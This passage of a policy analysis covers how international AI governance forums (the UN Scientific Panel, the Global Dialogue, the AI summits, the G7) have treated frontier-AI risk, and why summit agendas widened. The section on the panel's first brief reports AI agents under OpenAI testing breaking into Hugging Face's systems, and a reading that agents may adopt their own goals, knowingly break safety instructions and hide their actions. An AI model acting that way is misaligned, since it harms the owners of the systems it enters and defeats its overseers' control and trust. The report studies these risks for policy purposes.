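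The evidence on misuse is more concrete, at least for cyberattacks. In 2026 one model found a flaw that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025. In April 2026, with the help of advanced models, it fixed 423. Defenders benefited in both cases, but an attacker with the same models could have found the same flaws. The panel also noted that developers have almost no way to prevent misuse once anyone can download a model. For models that companies don't release for download, it rated the ability to prevent misuse as "maximum but currently insufficient".

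This is much more detailed than anything governments have agreed on at a summit since Seoul. But its agreement with the International AI Safety Report is weaker confirmation than it looks, because Bengio chairs both the panel and that report, and the panel repeatedly cites the report, including for its account of AI systems whose behaviour diverges from human goals. The UN panel's contribution is that 40 people from very different countries and fields, most of whom do not work on AI safety, put their names to the warning.

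In public, the co-chairs went further than the report, which says that catastrophe may follow if the gap stays open. Le Poidevin, reporting for Reuters, quotes Bengio as saying that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm, whether on its own or through malicious users. UN News' *‘The science is here’* reports that Ressa described the risks to societies, security and the human species as already "too high".

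### Gaps in the evidence, and no recommendations

The panel listed seven areas in which it could not yet draw confident conclusions, including AI's effects on productivity and jobs, its harm to the environment, and whether existing rules and voluntary codes work. One of the seven is about catastrophic risk. Studies indicate that AI is lowering the expertise needed to develop and use biological agents, but the panel wrote that the extent of the danger, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, "remain poorly understood".

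Loss of control is not among the seven areas, though the panel presented them as examples, so the omission may mean little. It is still odd, because elsewhere the panel said that ensuring agents behave as intended is an unsolved problem. Perhaps the members saw loss of control as an engineering failure for which the evidence was already clear enough.

The panel did not recommend any policy. The resolution asks for reports that are relevant to policy without prescribing it, a principle the IPCC also follows. According to Tanner and colleagues, the co-chairs argued that recommendations would politicise the panel's evidence.

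In practice, the panel still made what amounted to recommendations. It wrote that companies need legal incentives to develop safer systems, and that human oversight should become a measurable objective. It also called a platform at the UN "one promising option" for regular talks between developers, governments and scientists. This last proposal favours the UN, which hosts the panel.

The panel was more restrained on the question that Seoul's ministers had left open, and did not suggest what common thresholds for dangerous models should be. It observed that companies still set their own, without standard tests or outside verification. A proposal from 40 experts would have been useful to those ministers, but it would also have required a value judgment, as some of the OECD's experts had pointed out.

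### Is the panel independent?

The most careful criticism came a week after publication from five researchers at Umeå University in Sweden. In *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) argued that readers had no way to check the report for bias, though they did not accuse anyone of it. They are hardly opponents of the panel, since Virginia Dignum served on the advisory body that proposed it.

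They complained that the panel named its donors (Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund) without giving amounts or conditions, and that members had not published their financial interests. They also objected that the panel claimed a broad consensus in its report, while saying that no member had to endorse every point. The report did not show where members disagreed, they said, although recording disagreements was part of the panel's job. Their last complaint was that the panel warned against trusting developers' assessments of their own products, then used evidence from developers and groups close to them to show how fast AI was improving.

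Tucker and colleagues also complained that the report emphasized frontier AI and catastrophe and covered the everyday harms of existing systems in less depth. They thought this matched the research interests of some of the panel's best-known members, and they wanted the panel to explain how it had chosen its priorities.

The description of the report is only partly fair. Only one of its eight main findings, on AI agents, is mainly about systems that act beyond people's control. Four are about unequal inputs and outcomes, the divide between countries, disinformation, and human rights, including those of children. The panel also discussed deepfakes of women and girls, suicides after conversations with chatbots, and mistranslations in Tigrinya that could kill a patient. But the complaint about method is right, because a reader cannot tell why the panel chose these eight findings. Explaining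 the choice would satisfy critics on the left of the debate, and would also make it harder for a government to dismiss loss of control as Bengio's personal concern.

*How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) makes a different objection, that the panel described AI's harms as though people had not caused them. It approves of one sentence, which traced harm to "design and deployment decisions". The passages on loss of control are the most open to this criticism, because it is easy to describe a deceptive model without mentioning the company that trained it and put it on sale.

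The panel's own papers address some of these concerns. Its report states that the panel had full discretion over the content and that members promised not to take instructions from any government. The staff who helped draft and edit the report answered to the panel on substance. In September the panel's publicity added that its findings were "not subject to UN review or approval". By contrast, governments approve the IPCC's main summary line by line. These statements largely address the worry about states, but not members' financial interests, because a promise not to take instructions is no substitute for a public register of who pays whom. The General Assembly also made the money problem worse by telling the UN to support the panel from existing resources and inviting donations.

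### The Global Dialogue in Geneva

Governments met to discuss the report five days after it came out, at the first Global Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published*, compared with 28 countries at Bletchley. The ambassadors of El Salvador and Estonia co-chaired the meeting. The Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* interpreted this choice as an effort to shift influence away from the usual Western governments.

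On the eve of the meeting, UN News' *Global push for AI governance amid warnings of ‘catastrophic harm’* (2026) described the central question as whether AI could benefit everyone without causing catastrophic harm, but the meeting itself was about many other things.

In the opening speech (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety, Human Rights*), Guterres drew three warnings from the panel's report, about AI's speed, the concentration of power, and the difficulty of telling truth from lies. He put safety first among four priorities and asked for "common baselines for frontier systems" and common ways to verify risks. This request was closer to the unfinished work of Seoul than anything in the New Delhi declaration. But most of the passage on safety was about children, and he proposed a company pledge on child safety. The other priorities were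 human rights, capacity in developing countries, and disclosure of AI's environmental impact. He also called for a ban on autonomous weapons, while acknowledging that the Dialogue covered only civilian AI.

Delegations had different concerns about the most advanced AI, with Romania worried about what it might do and Russia worried that others might withhold it. *Reflections, Convergences and the Way Forward*, the United Nations' automatic transcript of the last afternoon, records Romania's representative calling for restraint where the stakes were gravest and welcoming direct talks between the leading AI powers. A Russian deputy minister complained that access to frontier technology was not universal, and offered to share Russia's experience and work with other countries on joint projects.

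Katie Strickland, a White House adviser, spoke for the United States about adoption, growth and liberty. The EU's representative, Roberto Viola, asked for a credible scientific baseline and warned of a race to the bottom. Costa Rica made one of the more practical proposals. It wanted countries to agree on shared terms and comparable ways of classifying risks before the next Dialogue, according to another United Nations transcript. This modest step would help because a government cannot act on a foreign test result if it does not know what the testers meant by "high risk".

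One of the co-chairs told the closing session that the panel had "asked us not to wait for certainty before acting". The panel had described the dilemma that clear evidence may come too late, but had deliberately not said what to do about it. Governments will treat a warning from scientists as a recommendation even when the scientists have not made one.

### What the co-chairs counted as agreement

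The co-chairs later published a summary with four areas of "emerging convergence", which UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reproduces. ODET is the UN office for digital technologies. The Dialogue had also had four themes, and the two lists correspond fairly closely:

| Theme of the Dialogue | Nearest area of convergence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| AI's opportunities and implications | AI holds promise for development if people weigh its opportunities against its risks | Any named catastrophic risk |
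| Bridging AI divides | Investment in infrastructure, computing power, data and skills | Little |
| Safe, secure and trustworthy AI; compatible approaches to governance | Cooperation on "inclusive and interoperable approaches" | Safety and security |
| Human rights, transparency and human oversight | Human rights, and protecting children from harm | Transparency and oversight |

None of the four areas mentions frontier AI, loss of control or catastrophic harm. The title of the third theme joined safety to "interoperability", which means making different countries' rules work together. The co-chairs listed convergence on interoperability but not on safety.

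Speakers in the session on safety did discuss the panel's evidence, minimum baselines and technical standards, but a list of convergences includes only what nobody objected to. Still, officials will take the four areas to the next meeting, and little in them looks like a response to the panel's report.

Governments had asked for this emphasis on capacity. In the consultations beforehand, they ranked it first, while most other groups ranked safety first. Urvashi Aneja, who runs a research studio in Goa, told the Dialogue that "the lack of oversight capacity" was among the least discussed AI divides, according to eTrade for all, a UN-led partnership on digital trade. The panel had also said that most countries lack the expertise to assess frontier models. Capacity and safety can therefore overlap, since money for capacity could pay for people who test AI as well as people who use it. The areas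 of convergence mention "technical and institutional capacity" without specifying whether it is for testing AI or using it.

Other UN work that week was clearly about access. The International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, held the first meeting of a commission of about 44 presidents, executives and agency heads. The commission made the 2.2 billion people who are still offline its priority.

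### The first brief

In July the panel suggested the environment, child safety and the effectiveness of AI rules as subjects for its first thematic briefs. It put another subject ahead of these because of an accident between May and July, in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose platform developers use to share models and data. On 21 September, as leaders gathered in New York for the General Assembly, the panel published a brief on the accident and on the risk of losing control of AI.

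The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's summary, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), quotes Bengio on three conditions that researchers had long feared: an AI with a goal its makers did not want, the capability to pursue it, and an environment that allows it to do so. All three had now occurred in a real system outside the laboratory. The panel's ordinary interpretation was that people had neglected basic cybersecurity and that safeguards were falling behind. It also offered a more serious one, that current training can lead agents to adopt their own goals, knowingly break safety instructions and hide what they have done.

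The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, but it refused to treat the uncertainty as a sign that AI would remain controllable. The two readings are compatible, because a better-protected network would have stopped these agents without changing what they were trying to do. The brief pointed to practices from aviation and medicine, such as incident reporting and independent scrutiny, and suggested that AI safety might be becoming a matter of collective security. That month, Bengio took similar evidence to the Security Council, where the limit to civilian AI does not apply.

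The experts could do this without any rule change because governments had left the choice of briefs to them. It is the clearest gain for frontier risk at the UN since 2023, and it came from the part of the system that governments control least.

It also renewed the argument about independence. Four days later, *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties* (Ahmed, 2026) reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed OpenAI and Anthropic, and that the UN had acknowledged conflicts of interest. The brief described OpenAI's failure to contain its own agents, so it did not obviously benefit OpenAI's funders. But the public register that Tucker and colleagues had asked for in July would have let readers judge the ties for themselves before a newspaper reported them.

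The panel's full report is due for the second Dialogue, in New York in May 2027. Guterres, who promoted both bodies, leaves office at the end of 2026. Experts at a Brookings meeting in July noted that the panel has a three-year mandate, while the Dialogue is currently due to meet only once more. This mismatch may matter more than his departure. Unless the General Assembly extends the Dialogue, the panel will keep reporting until early 2029 without the meeting that governments set up to hear its findings.

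## Why did the agendas move?

Frontier risk lost ground at the summits and in the G7 leaders' statements, but it gained some at the OECD and among the scientists who advise the UN. An explanation that fits only the summits is therefore incomplete. Six are worth testing, because they predict different dates and different patterns:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| The host sets the agenda | Agendas jump when the host changes; bodies without a rotating host change slowly |
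| US policy changed in 2025 | Agendas change after January 2025, most where the US has to approve the text |
| Governments came to compete for investment and computing power | Change begins with the AI boom of 2023, and hosts use meetings to attract money |
| Wider membership brought in countries that put development first | Agendas widen when poorer countries join |
| Companies influenced the agenda | Frontier risk fades where company executives help with the planning |
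| Officials doubted the evidence | Agendas follow the evidence, so frontier risk returns as the evidence gets stronger |

Several of these explanations could be true at once. Dates help to tell them apart, and the most useful is the date France settled its plans for the Paris summit.

### France decided before the American election

When governments met in Seoul in May 2024, they were already calling the planned French summit the "AI Action Summit". On 19 July its chief organiser, Anne Bouverot, explained the choice of name on the podcast of the Washington AI Network (2024). She said that talk of safety tended to focus on risks and "prevent people from being on the front foot". She already had several tracks in mind, including public-interest AI and the future of work. She also said that France wanted only to review companies' existing voluntary commitments on testing, not to seek new ones.

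Bouverot said in the interview that she did not know who would win the US presidential election. Five days later, Pouget wrote in *France’s AI Summit Is a Chance to Reshape Global Narratives on AI* (2024) that France had "deprioritized" the risks of misuse and loss of control. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025), groups of outside participants had been meeting since the summer of 2024 to prepare the themes. So France had settled the direction of its summit by July 2024 at the latest, more than three months before Donald Trump's victory.

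The agenda had begun to widen even earlier, in Seoul, while Joe Biden was president. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* overstates Seoul's focus on safety when it describes Paris as a move away from "an exclusive focus on safety". As Pouget noticed at the time, South Korea had already taken "safety" out of the summit's name and made innovation and inclusion core pillars. The change of government in Washington can't have caused either decision, though it may have pushed the agenda further afterwards.

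These dates are consistent with the host setting each summit's agenda. In a commentary for the Atlantic Council, a Washington think tank, Trisha Ray argues that a summit's success depends on the host's commitment, resources and priorities. She also quotes S. Krishnan of India's IT ministry, who said in September 2025 that AI was "probably the last opportunity" for the Global South to grow rich before its people grew old. A government with that view is unlikely to organise its summit around loss of control of AI. The OECD could not have changed course as quickly, because it has no rotating host and revised its main AI standard through a committee and a vote of ministers.

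However, the host's power explains only why the agenda could change, not why it kept changing in the same direction. South Korea, France, India and Switzerland all chose broader agendas than Bletchley's. NATO moved the same way without a summit host choosing a theme. Kraus notes that NATO published a revised AI strategy in 2024 that warned about misuse, and in the same month began to plan for faster adoption. A year later, it promised to adopt new technologies within 24 months of identifying a need, and accepted some procedural risk to do so.

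### What changed in Washington

The US led much of the international work on AI risk under Biden. Kraus lists the first major General Assembly resolution on AI, the American signature on the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and an agreement with Xi Jinping on limiting AI in nuclear decisions. The Trump administration saw much of this kind of work as a threat to American companies. Its 2025 AI Action Plan said that too many international efforts had promoted "burdensome regulations" or vague codes of conduct with "cultural agendas". A February 2025 order set out plans for tariffs and other measures against countries whose rules harmed US technology firms.

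According to Kraus, a dispute about culture and trade has affected work on biological weapons because some Republicans regard "AI safety" as a euphemism for left-wing social policy. They have some reason to, because the G7's code of conduct covers misinformation, diversity and climate change as well as biological threats. An administration that dislikes part of such a package may reject all of it. The British institute's behaviour fits this account. When it replaced "safety" with "security" in its name in February 2025, it also said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, but it continued to test for loss of control.

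The best evidence for American influence is the statement that G7 leaders issued in Canada in June 2025. The group had the same members as in 2023, when it agreed a voluntary code for developers that included testing for biological threats, so wider membership cannot explain the change. Canada's role as host is not an obvious explanation either, since the country had recently founded an AI safety institute. But the leaders needed Trump's agreement, and he had imposed tariffs on their countries and talked of annexing Canada. Kraus suggests that leaders who wanted to calm relations with Washington were reluctant to push AI policies it disliked. RUSI's account of the demands that the US reportedly made about the Paris statement also suggests American influence.

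US opposition had much less effect on texts that the US could not block. The US voted against appointing the UN Scientific Panel, and five months later the panel wrote more explicitly about losing control of AI than any government had in a summit declaration.

The US was also taking frontier risk more seriously at home than its diplomacy suggested. Tanner and colleagues describe two steps it took in 2026. In May the renamed American institute announced agreements to evaluate models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI before release. On 2 June Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which created a classified process for deciding which frontier models were powerful enough to be covered. Developers of those models could give the government up to 30 days' access before release. The scheme is voluntary, and the order rules out any licensing requirement. The order doesn't mention testing. It puts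 the Treasury and two security agencies in charge and gives the institute's parent agency a consulting role.

A little over three weeks later, the US and 34 other countries signed a joint statement in Washington that took a pro-growth approach to AI. So the administration was treating frontier models as a security problem at home while presenting AI to its partners mainly as an opportunity. For the US, at least, the frontier-model risks discussed at Bletchley had become more a national concern than an international one.

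American statements on AI risk became less dismissive in autumn 2026, but there is no good evidence that the shift had changed any international agenda by early December. No AI summit or Global Dialogue meeting took place that autumn. The Swiss government had chosen its priorities for Geneva in August, and the pressure to revise them came from its own parliament. The UN Scientific Panel wrote its September brief on loss of control in response to an accident. The shift may still affect agendas later, since the experts convened by Tanner and colleagues in July agreed that American engagement would improve any forum's chances of progress.

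### Money, chips and suspicion

France changed its mind about regulating powerful models well before it planned a summit. According to Kraus, France proposed extending the EU's AI Act to general-purpose models about 18 months before it joined Germany and Italy in late 2023 to oppose binding rules for them. The three governments wanted European firms to have a voice in "the global race of AI". Between France's proposal and its reversal, OpenAI released ChatGPT and the French start-up Mistral raised €105 million.

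The sums then grew quickly. In March 2024 the French Artificial Intelligence Commission, a government-appointed group of experts that Bouverot co-chaired, estimated that AI could add €250–420 billion to France's yearly output within ten years. In May the French government announced €360 million for nine university research clusters. On the eve of the Paris summit, President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of private investment and, according to the business magazine Managers, compared it with Stargate, an American plan to spend at least $500 billion on AI infrastructure.

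Most governments were far behind in the competition over AI. By Kraus's figures, the US had about 75% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in 2025 and China had 15%, leaving about 10% for everyone else. Governments sharing that 10% may worry that precautions will keep them from catching up. *From Safety To Action* (Neuillé, 2025) points out that France wanted more independence from the great powers, but that Mistral still needed American chips and investors. A summit about innovation with India as co-chair suited both France's wish for independence and Mistral's need for American support.

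Competition also made safety rules look suspicious. Biden had ordered American cloud providers to report to the government when foreigners used their machines to train powerful models, officially because such models could be dangerous. According to Pouget, the French commission saw the order as an attempt to slow down foreign developers, make economic espionage easier and reinforce American domination, and it seemed unimpressed by the reporting duties the US had placed on its own companies. Officials who think this way will see a summit on frontier risk as a meeting on American and British terms, and "openness" as the natural response.

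Britain fits the competition explanation less neatly. Rishi Sunak wanted jobs and influence from AI as much as Macron did, but he still hosted a summit about catastrophic risks. He hoped to make Britain the home of AI safety regulation, so focusing on safety also promoted Britain. This explanation therefore predicts that hosts will use a summit to promote themselves, but what they promote depends on what they think they are good at. Later hosts had less to gain from promoting safety because Britain had already claimed it.

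### Companies pulled both ways

The French commission is also the strongest example of possible company influence. In the talk *AI impact, futures stakes, and governance* (2024), one member, Gaël Varoquaux, counted eight technology executives among its 15 experts. The members included Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, and Cédric O, a Mistral co-founder and former French minister for digital affairs. In 2023 O had warned that the AI Act "could kill Mistral" if it cost too much to comply with. Bouverot told the Washington AI Network that France had volunteered to host the summit partly because of the commission's report.

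This shows that companies had an opportunity to shape the French agenda, but not that they used it to remove frontier risk. Lobbying by Mistral explains France's position on the AI Act, where the company had a clear interest, better than it explains the agenda of a summit that could not bind the company. A start-up would also be unlikely to ask for two of the summit's themes, the future of work and public-interest AI.

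Other companies pushed in the opposite direction. The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic helped put the risk of extinction from AI on the political agenda in 2023, and executives still gave more specific warnings than governments did at the New Delhi summit. Executives attended both the summit with a narrow agenda and those with broad ones, so their presence can't explain why the agendas differed.

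Technology companies' standing in other forums is growing. CCIA (2026), an association of technology companies, asked for industry to take part in the Global Dialogue "on equal footing with governments". The commission that the UN's telecommunications agency launched in July 2026 includes presidents and the heads of Nvidia and Amazon, according to Tanner and colleagues. The commission's priority of getting more people online would give both companies more customers, but many poorer governments want it too, so it is hard to tell who chose it.

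### What officials believed

The French Artificial Intelligence Commission wrote in its 2024 report that today's AI "will not lead to the end of humanity". It called an existential threat "still hypothetical" and wrote that such prospects could not be the "alpha and omega" of policy. It also cited a RAND Corporation study for the view that generative AI made weapons no easier to produce than an online search did.

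That was a defensible reading of the evidence in March 2024, and the interim International AI Safety Report reached much the same view two months later. But a footnote in the French commission's report attributes the one-sentence statement about extinction to the open letter that called for a six-month pause, which suggests the commission had not studied the warnings very closely. It had not dismissed the subject altogether, though, since it wanted France to be able to evaluate the most advanced systems.

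Tech Policy Press' *AI Safety Met the Guillotine in Paris. Good Riddance*, a commentary that welcomed the new agenda, goes further and claims that policymakers had been "embarrassed to be seen validating these science-fiction fears" and adopted the vague term "AI safety" to keep everyone happy. This fits the French organisers better than Sunak, who had quoted the extinction statement himself. But the French government was not consistent either. It signed the Bletchley Declaration, and in May 2024 it issued a joint declaration with China that dealt with existential risk from AI, as Neuillé notes.

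Doubts about the evidence for frontier risk explain the French choice of 2024 reasonably well, but they explain the New Delhi declaration of 2026 poorly. Between the Paris and New Delhi summits, the evidence on biological misuse became more worrying. If doubts had been driving the agenda, this better evidence should have brought frontier risk back, but governments adopted a declaration without the word "risk".

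Incidents may persuade people when reports do not. The accident at OpenAI changed the subject of the UN Scientific Panel's first brief. Experts at the July meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe disagreed about whether incidents would have the same effect in China. Some thought Chinese policymakers would take catastrophic risk seriously only when they saw evidence of artificial general intelligence. Others thought American actions and new frontier models had already begun to change the policymakers' position.

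Doubt about the risks of AI is hard to separate from economic interest. A government that hopes to attract AI companies has a reason to believe that the risks are exaggerated, and the French commission expressed both that hope and that belief in the same report.

### What governments asked the UN for

Before the first Global Dialogue, the UN asked governments and others for their priorities and received more than 1,500 written submissions. Governments were the only type of respondent to put capacity-building first, while most other groups put safety first, according to the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Transparency, accountability and human oversight also ranked high. In more than 500 submissions, respondents asked for the process to continue after July, IT-Online reported.

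This supports the idea that countries with development needs widened the agenda, but two details of the questionnaire make the support weaker than it looks. Respondents could choose up to four of seven themes, and the theme that the UN summarised as "safety" was "safe, secure and trustworthy AI", which a charity worried about biased lending could choose as easily as a laboratory worried about loss of control.

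Respondents were also asked which themes were priorities for "active engagement by your entity", not which problems were most serious. The OECD (2026) explained that its own selection reflected what it could contribute. A ministry in a poor country can run a training programme but can do very little about an AI model developed in California, so it might put capacity first even if frontier risk worried it more.

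The split also isn't simply between rich and poor countries. According to the Global Network Initiative, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other group. Even if each of the UN's 193 member states had written once, governments would have sent only about an eighth of the total, so much of the material from Asia and Africa must have come from people outside government. Most types of non-governmental respondent ranked safety first, but the published rankings aren't broken down by region, so this evidence is only suggestive.

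Governments' preferences do seem to have affected what the Dialogue produced. The new initiatives listed by the United Nations include the pledge on child safety and a global network for cooperation on AI capacity-building. The United Nations lists the co-chairs' points of agreement as the co-chairs' own observations, which governments had not negotiated.

### African governments and AI risk

*Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* (Iluobe and Selvan, 2026) looks more closely at African governments, which Bletchley mostly left out. It covers 35 speeches, press releases and other public statements made from 2023 to 2026 by ten governments and the African Union, as well as the AI strategies or policy frameworks of 13 countries and the African Union. Iluobe and Selvan coded each text by hand for tone and for how much it emphasised development and safety, because there were too few documents for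 a statistical program to sort reliably.

All 14 strategies received the highest rating for development. Nigeria's, for example, connects AI to the country's ambition to become a trillion-dollar economy. The public statements were nearly as uniform, with only Morocco's rated medium. The ratings for safety varied much more:

| Safety rating | Strategies | Public statements |
|---|---|---|
| High | Morocco, Nigeria | Morocco |
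| Medium-high | African Union, Ethiopia, Ghana, Kenya, Rwanda | African Union, Kenya, South Africa |
| Medium | South Africa | Ghana, Nigeria, Rwanda |
| Low | Benin, Côte d'Ivoire, Egypt, Mauritania, Senegal, Zambia | Côte d'Ivoire, Ethiopia, Uganda, Zambia |

Even a high rating rarely meant attention to frontier risk. When governments discussed dangers, they nearly always meant disinformation, privacy, bias, cybersecurity or lost jobs. Iluobe and Selvan found little about what they call structural risks, which include concentrated power, weakened human oversight and advanced systems that pursue goals harmful to people.

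Iluobe and Selvan accept limited resources as part of the explanation, but they deny that safety can wait, since disinformation and the misuse of surveillance are already harming Africans. They also offer a more practical explanation. A ministry can respond to a privacy breach with a familiar kind of law and point to the victims, whereas the problem of concentrated power over AI is diffuse and hard to turn into policy.

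The study is limited as evidence about the summits. Its ratings are the judgment of two researchers who want governments to pay more attention to safety, and it includes no comparison with other continents. The researchers stress that Africa is not unique in putting adoption first.

The results still suggest how inviting more countries could change a summit. Kenya, Nigeria and Rwanda, the only African countries at Bletchley, all have strategies with a safety rating of medium-high or better, though attending the summit may have influenced what they later wrote. African delegates will probably talk less about risk at a summit that also includes Benin, Senegal and Zambia.

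However, poorer countries did not start the change. Leaders of ten wealthy countries and the EU were the first to give innovation and inclusivity equal standing with safety, in the Seoul Declaration. The G7 dropped the subject of safety without admitting any new members. The UN, which has the widest membership, produced the most explicit warning about loss of control, because scientists wrote it.

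### Shopping for a forum

Governments can also change an agenda by taking an issue to whichever body suits them best, which political scientists call forum shopping. A government that expects to lose a vote at the UN, for example, may start a smaller group with partners who already agree with it. The two leading AI powers have each set up their own groups since 2025.

The American one is Pax Silica, which the State Department launched in December 2025 to secure supplies of semiconductors, AI systems and rare earths. Its founding declaration is not binding. Ten partners, including Germany, the EU and Argentina, joined at a second meeting in June 2026, bringing the total to 24. Tanner and colleagues describe plans for three grants of between $1 million and $50 million. The grants would fund a system to speed up shipments of chips and minerals by checking their origin, with a first trial in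 Panama's ports.

China's Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and 29 countries signed the agreement to establish it a year later. Its headquarters will probably be in Shanghai. China presents the organization as a partner that helps countries build their own AI, unlike an exclusive Western club.

Experts at the July meeting said Pax Silica had no public plan and too little money for its ambitions. Some described the Chinese organisation as more of an "optics exercise", with no Western members and few African ones, and thought China had done more for other countries by releasing open models.

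Neither grouping has catastrophic risk as its main purpose. Both offer members access to technology, which many governments had wanted from the later summits. After the US government held up the release of Anthropic's Fable 5, many of Pax Silica's signatories wanted assurances that they would keep their access to American frontier models. This comes close to Pouget's 2024 warning that countries might accept American security rules as "the price of access to the technology".

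Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) concludes that the UN's Global Dialogue cannot compete with the two groupings or bind the countries that lead them. It says the UN could help make other countries' rules compatible. But countries can take part in more than one forum. El Salvador joined Pax Silica in late June, less than two weeks before its ambassador co-chaired the Dialogue. Costa Rica joined Pax Silica at the same time and made one of the Dialogue's more practical proposals.

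Forum shopping helps to explain where work on frontier risk went after the Paris summit. It cannot explain why the summits' own agenda changed, because both groupings came after Paris. The US stayed in the network of safety institutes, which does not include China, but opposed the UN panel and left the International AI Safety Report's panel. Those choices make sense for a government that wants to study dangerous models with partners it trusts and avoid discussing them with everyone else.

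### How the explanations rank

The explanations work best in combination. The summits' format let each host choose a theme, competition for investment gave most hosts the same reason to choose growth, and American policy then made it harder to return to risk. By strength of evidence, the order is:

1. **The host.** Bouverot's interview shows an organiser making the choice months before outside pressure from the Trump administration was possible. The explanation applies mainly to the summits, and says nothing about why hosts agreed with one another.
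2. **Competition for investment and computing power.** This is the best account of the direction. It fits France from 2023 and the promotional aims of India and Switzerland, although Britain shows that the same motive can lead a host to choose safety.
3. **US policy.** The evidence is strong for the G7 statement of 2025 and fairly good for the wording in Paris. It is poor for the wider agenda itself, which is older.
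4. **Wider membership.** Governments clearly want capacity, and this probably helped to shape the New Delhi declaration and the Global Dialogue. It came too late to explain Seoul or the French programme.
5. **Doubt about the evidence.** The French organisers were open about theirs. But frontier risk kept fading from the summit declarations as the evidence improved, and the doubts may have been partly a result of the wish for investment.
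6. **Company influence.** Executives had access everywhere and wanted different things. A draft agenda with a company's changes marked on it would move this explanation up the list, but no such document has come to light.

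## Was the wider agenda a mistake, and could the summits have kept their focus?

The summits could move away from frontier risk quickly because each host chose the theme. People disagree about whether that was a loss, partly because it is easy to confuse the hosts' choice of topics with their choice of which countries to invite.

### A forum with no replacement

Lucia Velasco and Nicolas Miailhe, who both had doubts about the breadth of the New Delhi summit, had earlier co-written *The Future of the AI Summit Series*, an Oxford Martin School study that proposed reforms to the series. The study argued that no other forum dealt specifically with the most capable AI systems. China does not belong to the G7, the OECD or the network of safety institutes. Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed on limits to AI in nuclear decisions, but the companies that build the models were not involved. Only the summits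 brought the US, China and the leading developers together to discuss catastrophic risk.

On this view, widening the agenda was a mistake. The UN and others were already working on access and development, as Transformer points out, so those subjects gained little from another forum, while frontier risk lost its only one. Velasco also makes a practical case for a small group, telling Transformer that it would make no sense to discuss with every country a new model that "has shown signs of rogue behavior" in one particular facility. Governments will share that kind of information with very few others, if they share it at all.

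The summits had produced less three-way discussion than the argument implies. British organisers kept China out of the testing session at Bletchley, and China did not endorse the ministers' statement in Seoul. The discussion that later hosts supposedly wasted had led to one joint declaration and support for a scientific report. By 2026 the summits were also no longer the only place to discuss the subject. The UN Scientific Panel has both American and Chinese members. In September, without waiting for the next AI summit, 22 heads of state and government called for stricter international oversight of the most capable AI (Reich, 2026, *Drei-Punkte-Plan formuliert*).

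There may also have been little opportunity left to waste by February 2025, when J. D. Vance went to Paris with no wish to discuss safety. The Paris summit ended without an American signature, as a summit about catastrophic risk might well have done, so it is hard to see what France would have lost by keeping that subject on the agenda.

### More people in the room

The best argument for a wider summit is that countries that do not build frontier models also bear the risks. A pandemic started with the help of AI would spread to them too, and American developers have no special authority to decide how much danger Kenya should accept. These countries also have to help prevent misuse, because anyone can download an open model. Niki Iliadis and Rachel Adams made a version of this case before the New Delhi summit, when they criticised the AI safety field for leaving out the Global South.

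People who wanted a narrow agenda can reply that India could have invited everyone and still discussed frontier risk. In principle they are right, since 40 experts from 37 countries signed the UN panel's warning about loss of control. Doing this with governments is harder, since they ranked capacity-building first when the UN asked for their priorities. Inviting more governments tends to change the subject unless someone is responsible for keeping frontier risk on the agenda.

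Supporters of a wider summit can reasonably object that the proposed smaller group would be less representative than the 2023 summit, which critics called unrepresentative. The Oxford Martin School study lists 15 countries and the EU as likely members of a core group. None of the 15 is in Africa or Latin America. The list leaves out 13 of the 28 countries that endorsed the Bletchley Declaration, including Brazil and Kenya, although Kenya belongs to the network of safety institutes.

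### Neither safety nor inclusion

*What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?* (Alanoca and Okolo, 2026) argues that the later summits failed by both standards. It says France and India turned away from safety and governance to promote innovation and national AI companies, and let those companies set much of the tone. It credits New Delhi as the first summit people could attend without an invitation. But civil society groups had no part in the main discussions on the day the big companies' chief executives appeared, and the only all-women panel came last on the final day, in a distant room. The dates also clashed with Chinese New Year and the start of Ramadan, which kept some people away.

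A clash of dates is more likely a sign of poor planning than of corporate influence, and a session's being last is also weak evidence, since one of them has to be. The New Delhi declaration is much better evidence, because it leaves out human rights, privacy and bias. If the summit had given more people a real say, the declaration would probably have mentioned at least one of these subjects.

The Indian organisers could answer that many delegations wanted trade. A government without its own computing power has to get it from someone else, so a hall full of suppliers is useful to it. This is a reasonable defence of holding a trade fair, but it doesn't explain why governments should negotiate a declaration on AI there.

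Transformer also accused France and India of treating the summits as trade shows, but blamed the breadth of the agenda. Alanoca and Okolo blame the companies' influence and want civil society groups to help design the agenda. A return to the Bletchley format would not satisfy them, because they think the summits never made society's concerns central.

The Seoul summit is the best evidence that widening the agenda was not itself the mistake. Governments there added innovation and inclusivity, and still obtained safety commitments from companies and planned to work on risk thresholds. The mistake was that later hosts let the plan for thresholds lapse, which they did not have to do in order to discuss jobs, energy or access to computing power.

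### Why nobody could hold the hosts to the old agenda

A South Korean official who wanted risk thresholds on the Paris agenda in late 2024 could only have asked the French to add them, because the summits had no charter, no secretariat and no vote on the French programme. People with experience of the earlier summits had also moved on. Henry de Zoete, who led Britain's work on the Bletchley summit and helped negotiate the Seoul texts, stopped being the prime minister's AI adviser in July 2024, seven months before Paris.

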